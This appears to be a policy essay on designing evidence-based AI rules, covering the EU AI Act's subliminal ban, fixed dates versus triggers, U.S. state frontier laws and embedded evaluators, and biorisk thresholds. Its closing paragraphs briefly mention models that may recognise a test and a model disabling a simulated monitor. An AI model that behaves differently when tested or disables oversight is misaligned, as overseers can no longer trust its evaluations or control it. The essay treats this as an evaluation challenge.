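If a prohibition makes harm part of the offence, an authority must show harm, or a real likelihood of it, to win its case. The AI Act's ban on subliminal and manipulative techniques works this way, so it probably would not cover a subliminal advertisement for popcorn.

A prohibition that requires harm usually also specifies how the harm must occur, so it does not cover serious harm that happens some other way. In the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials concluded that the ban did not cover systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, because such systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. The harm was plain, but legislators had to write a new prohibition to cover it.

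The word "significant" is also hard to apply. The Commission thinks the ban may cover AI systems built for scams if the financial harm is significant, and it is waiting to see how national authorities interpret that. A €300 loss could leave one victim without heating for a month but barely affect another.

Even a well-drafted harm condition only tests what one company did, not whether the threat model behind the ban is right.

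### Triggers, and why the EU chose dates

A trigger is a measurable condition, set in advance, that switches a rule on or off. For example, the strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. Regulators can count users, so this trigger is hard to dispute. But it measures size rather than harm, and a small forum can harm a teenager more than a large one can.

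In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start date for part of the AI Act depend on when support for compliance was available. The Act classes some systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, and sets requirements for their data, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply, and the national authorities meant to supervise them, were late. Under the proposal, the requirements would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, or twelve months after for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Without that confirmation, they would apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

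William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's guide, warned that nobody knew when the standards would be ready or when the Commission would decide. According to a March 2026 briefing by Maria Niestadt of the European Parliament's research service, the small-business association SME United lobbied to have the start tied to standards, while the technology association CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates. Ireland also asked for fixed dates in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

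Cuatrecasas reported that Parliament and the Council of member states' governments both rejected the trigger. Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, citing "predictability and legal certainty" in its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The dates they chose, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, were the Commission's own final deadlines. The Commission's plan would also have started the duties by then, so companies were no less protected against late standards. But the public lost the chance of an earlier start. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that the standards were ready, the duties for hiring software would have begun on 1 June 2027, six months sooner.

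In return, companies and regulators know when to hire staff and what to budget for, and nobody can argue about whether the condition has been met. A fixed date also gives companies a reason to finish the technical standards they help to write. Under the Commission's plan, each month of delay in finishing the standards could have postponed the companies' duties by a month. Now companies that delay the standards may have to comply without them.

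But a fixed start date doesn't depend on the facts, and legislators can move it. The original date, 2 August 2026, was also fixed, and the regulation that postponed it appeared nine days before that date. Denmark wanted guidance to be available at least six months before the duties begin, but the preamble to the European Union's final regulation only calls for the Commission to have support ready "in due time". If the standards are late again, companies will have a precedent for asking for more time.

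A trigger and a date were two options worth comparing, but the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying there were no such options. It estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

This trigger would have measured whether companies were ready to comply. It would not have made the duties apply sooner if high-risk systems began hurting people, or cancelled them if the systems proved safe.

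### Rules that make companies produce evidence

Three American states have chosen rules of this kind for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required these companies to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes this as the first state law to do so.

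Publishing a safety framework shows that a company has a plan, but the plan may be poor. The Illinois audits add an outsider who can check more than the published document. Incident reports depend on the company noticing the incident and recognising it as serious. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

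Casper and colleagues argue that compulsory records change behaviour because outsiders can use them. They propose letting courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that careless companies stand out. In February 2025 they checked seven jurisdictions against their 15 proposed rules and found that none allowed this. The EU had nine of the 15 fully in place, and the United States had one. To the objection that disclosure leads to heavier regulation, they reply that it would do so only if the disclosures persuaded legislators. That is a good answer for the public, but the prospect of regulation also gives companies a reason to disclose as little of interest as they can.

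Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see what the company leaves out of its reports. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

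Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station in large banks. But a bank examiner works for the government and does not need the bank's agreement to be there, while the AI evaluators depend on terms they negotiated with the companies they assess.

### Making the developer prove it

A law can also require the company to show that its product is safe, as drug companies must. The EU did this in a limited way in its 2026 ban on nudifiers, which requires adequate safeguards for any system that could foreseeably make the banned images. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. This requirement is fair because the provider can try thousands of prompts and count the failures.

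The same demand for proof becomes impossible to meet when the alleged harm is vague or distant. No chatbot company, for example, could prove that its product will never weaken democracy. Large companies can also afford proofs that small ones cannot, and a company that designs its own tests can choose easy ones.

Lawmakers can split the burden of proof. The company has to run specified tests and hand over the results, and the regulator has to show from those results that a restriction is justified. This suits most claims that media cause harm, because the company holds the data but cannot reasonably prove that its product is harmless.

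### Review and sunset clauses

A review clause requires somebody to reassess a rule by a set date. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, so the first year ended in August 2025. The Commission delivered its first report on 20 May 2026, more than nine months later, and says the next assessment is due in 2026.

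To gather evidence, officials consulted governments, received 547 responses to a public consultation and sorted 3,791 incidents from an international database that relies mostly on news reports. About 30 percent of the incidents deserved a closer look, and two-thirds of those concerned practices that were prohibited or might need to be. But the Commission concluded that it had too little practical experience to judge how the bans were working. That was reasonable, because the rules for enforcing them did not apply until August 2026.

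The more lasting problem is how the Commission reviews the prohibitions. It asks whether new harmful practices fall outside the list and whether other EU laws leave a gap. This review can only lead to a longer list, because nobody has to ask whether a prohibited practice has turned out to be harmless. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses has criteria for removal, and the Commission can amend that list itself, whereas only legislators can change the prohibitions.

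The Commission also applied its standard of evidence unevenly. It declined to extend the ban on emotion recognition because it had no evidence that the existing rules were inadequate, but it did not ask for evidence that subliminal techniques work. It mentioned those techniques only in passing, in a discussion of AI companions. It also counted people who skipped the consultation's question about the prohibitions as satisfied with the current list.

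A sunset clause is stronger because the rule ends unless legislators renew it. They may still have little evidence when they vote, as happened with Britain's 1955 law on horror comics. A sunset clause can also end a good rule, since opponents only have to delay the renewal until time runs out. It therefore suits a ban whose lapse would hurt few people. Where the possible harm is irreversible, the rule should continue unless legislators end it.

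### An evaluation that starts before the law

Reviewers need data from before the law as well as after it. Australia planned for this when it barred under-16s from holding social media accounts. According to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*, researchers surveyed families before the law and will follow them for more than two years. They published their study plan in a public registry and will link the survey answers to education and health records. Eleven outside academics, including Amy Orben, advise them. A government department, rather than the regulator that enforces the law, will lead the planned review, which will draw on the researchers' findings.

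Australia's evaluation of its law is far better than anything governments did for comics or subliminal advertising, but the law's design makes the evaluation difficult. The law took effect everywhere on the same day, so researchers can't compare the children it covers with other Australian children of the same age. If it had begun in New South Wales six months before the other states, they could have compared children of the same age in the same months, with and without the law. Legislators could easily have arranged this, although parents in the later states might have objected.

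No one has said which result would change the law. The regulator writes that the findings "will inform" how it applies the age limit, which does not commit the government to any action. Most children with accounts kept them in the first months, so the reviewers may well receive an inconclusive result in 2027, and they have no agreed way to respond if that happens.

### Room for research

A ban can stop the experiments that would show whether it is needed. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Companies and researchers were unsure how far the exemption reached, for example in early research on medicines, and the Commission promised guidance as a priority in its 2025 proposal.

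The 2026 ban on systems that make child abuse images allows testers to check whether a system complies. Compliance testing is enough when nobody doubts the harm, but when the threat itself is in doubt, researchers also need permission to test the banned technique on people. The European ban on subliminal advertising has no such exemption, so an advertiser cannot run the broadcast experiment that would settle whether the threat is real.

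A company could abuse a research exemption by labeling any trial of a new feature as research. Requiring researchers to publish their plan in advance and their results afterwards would discourage this, because a company interested only in profit would probably avoid the publicity.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that combines several of these tools. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their labs. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

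Like the EU's fixed dates, the waiting period is easy for everyone to check and plan around, but it lasts equally long whether the evaluators find nothing or something alarming, unless the government uses its power to block. It is also short. The 2026 trial of novices doing virus work took eight weeks in the laboratory alone, so researchers could finish a similar trial in time only if they had prepared it beforehand.

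David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry or its largest firms shape regulation to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The charge is plausible. Anthropic already hosts evaluators, so the law would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

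However, the waiting period would restrict the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models and gain most from using them. An interested party can also propose a good rule, as Vicary did when he suggested compulsory disclosure of subliminal messages. Whether the plan amounts to regulatory capture depends on details Congress could settle, such as whether small developers are exempt and whether the government or the company chooses the evaluators.

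### The subliminal ban, redrafted

The existing ban on subliminal techniques is a good example to redraft, because the evidence for it is weak and it imposes little burden. A version tied to evidence might read as follows, with illustrative figures.

1. **Threat model.** Software that adapts to each user may find words, sounds or vibrations that the user does not notice, repeat them for weeks, and so lead the user into serious losses or injury.
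2. **Prohibition.** No company may use such hidden signals on the public to promote conduct that is reasonably likely to cause significant physical, psychological or financial harm. A signal is hidden if fewer than one in ten users report noticing it when asked immediately afterwards.
3. **Disclosure.** A company that uses hidden signals for any other purpose must tell its users and register the purpose and all test results. The penalty for failing to do so is modest.
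4. **Research exemption.** Researchers may test hidden signals on adult volunteers who know that such signals may appear, if the choices involved are harmless. They must publish their plan in advance and their results within a year.
5. **Evaluation.** The government commissions two independent trials before the prohibition starts.
6. **Review date.** The prohibition expires after four years unless legislators renew it. The disclosure duty remains.

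The harm condition applies to the conduct that the company promotes, such as reckless borrowing. A company therefore could not escape the prohibition by arguing that hidden signals do not work, as it might be able to under the present Act. The trials and the review would examine whether the signals work, since that bears on the rule itself.

The law should also specify in advance which findings will end the prohibition, widen it or allow its renewal. Suppose legislators decide that a shift of two percentage points in people's choices is the smallest that matters. On a gambling app with a million users, that could mean 20,000 more people placing a bet. If both trials rule out a shift that large, the prohibition lapses. If both find a shift of at least two points that chance is unlikely to explain, the prohibition widens to cover all advertising and political messages. After any other result,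 legislators may renew it once while researchers repeat the trials.

If about half of people would choose the product anyway and the true effect is zero, each trial would need about 13,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a two-point shift. A legislator who wanted to rule out a one-point shift would need four times as many. A large platform could recruit that many from its users, and might earn some goodwill by running the trials.

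One weakness of the draft is that its trials would measure only harmless choices, such as which song to play, because researchers cannot ask volunteers to take ruinous loans. Hidden signals might influence a desperate gambler differently. A month-long trial would also miss effects that build up over years. And people who think hidden influence is wrong even when it fails will not accept that a prohibition should depend on an experiment. The draft includes the disclosure duty for them, and that duty would stay in force whatever the trials find.

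### A catastrophic risk

The same approach needs changing for the fear that AI will help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. Legislators cannot wait for an attack, or let the rule lapse just because none has happened, so the trigger has to be something researchers can measure beforehand, namely how much the model improves a novice's chances of success.

The prohibition would bar developers from releasing a model above a set level of ability without strong biological safeguards. Laboratory trials take months, so the law would also need a quick test. Evaluators would compare each new model's scores on written and simulated tasks with those of the last model to go through a full trial. If the new model scored higher by more than a set margin, the safeguards would become compulsory at once. They could be relaxed only after a trial with a harmless virus had ruled out, say, a threefold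 rise in novices' success.

The subliminal draft eventually lets its ban expire if the evidence remains uncertain. Here, uncertainty counts against the developer because the possible harm is far greater and irreversible.

The choice of threshold can change whether a model passes. The models in the 2026 trial would have passed a threefold limit and failed a twofold one, because the estimated range for their benefit ran up to 2.62. A stricter limit makes sense for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies and users can remove the safeguards.

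Approved laboratories would need an exemption to use models without safeguards, as the researchers in that trial did. Outside experts should review the tests every six months, since they soon become outdated as models improve. Evaluators would also need to see how a model reached its answers, to check whether it had recognised the test. The rule would widen if a trial showed a large benefit to trained biologists, and narrow if one ruled out any meaningful benefit to novices.

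Loss of control is harder to handle this way. Researchers can observe a model disabling a simulated monitor, but they have no test comparable to the virus trial, with a success rate everyone can count. Until they do, a dated waiting period like Amodei's may be more practical, provided outside evaluators use the time to test the model.
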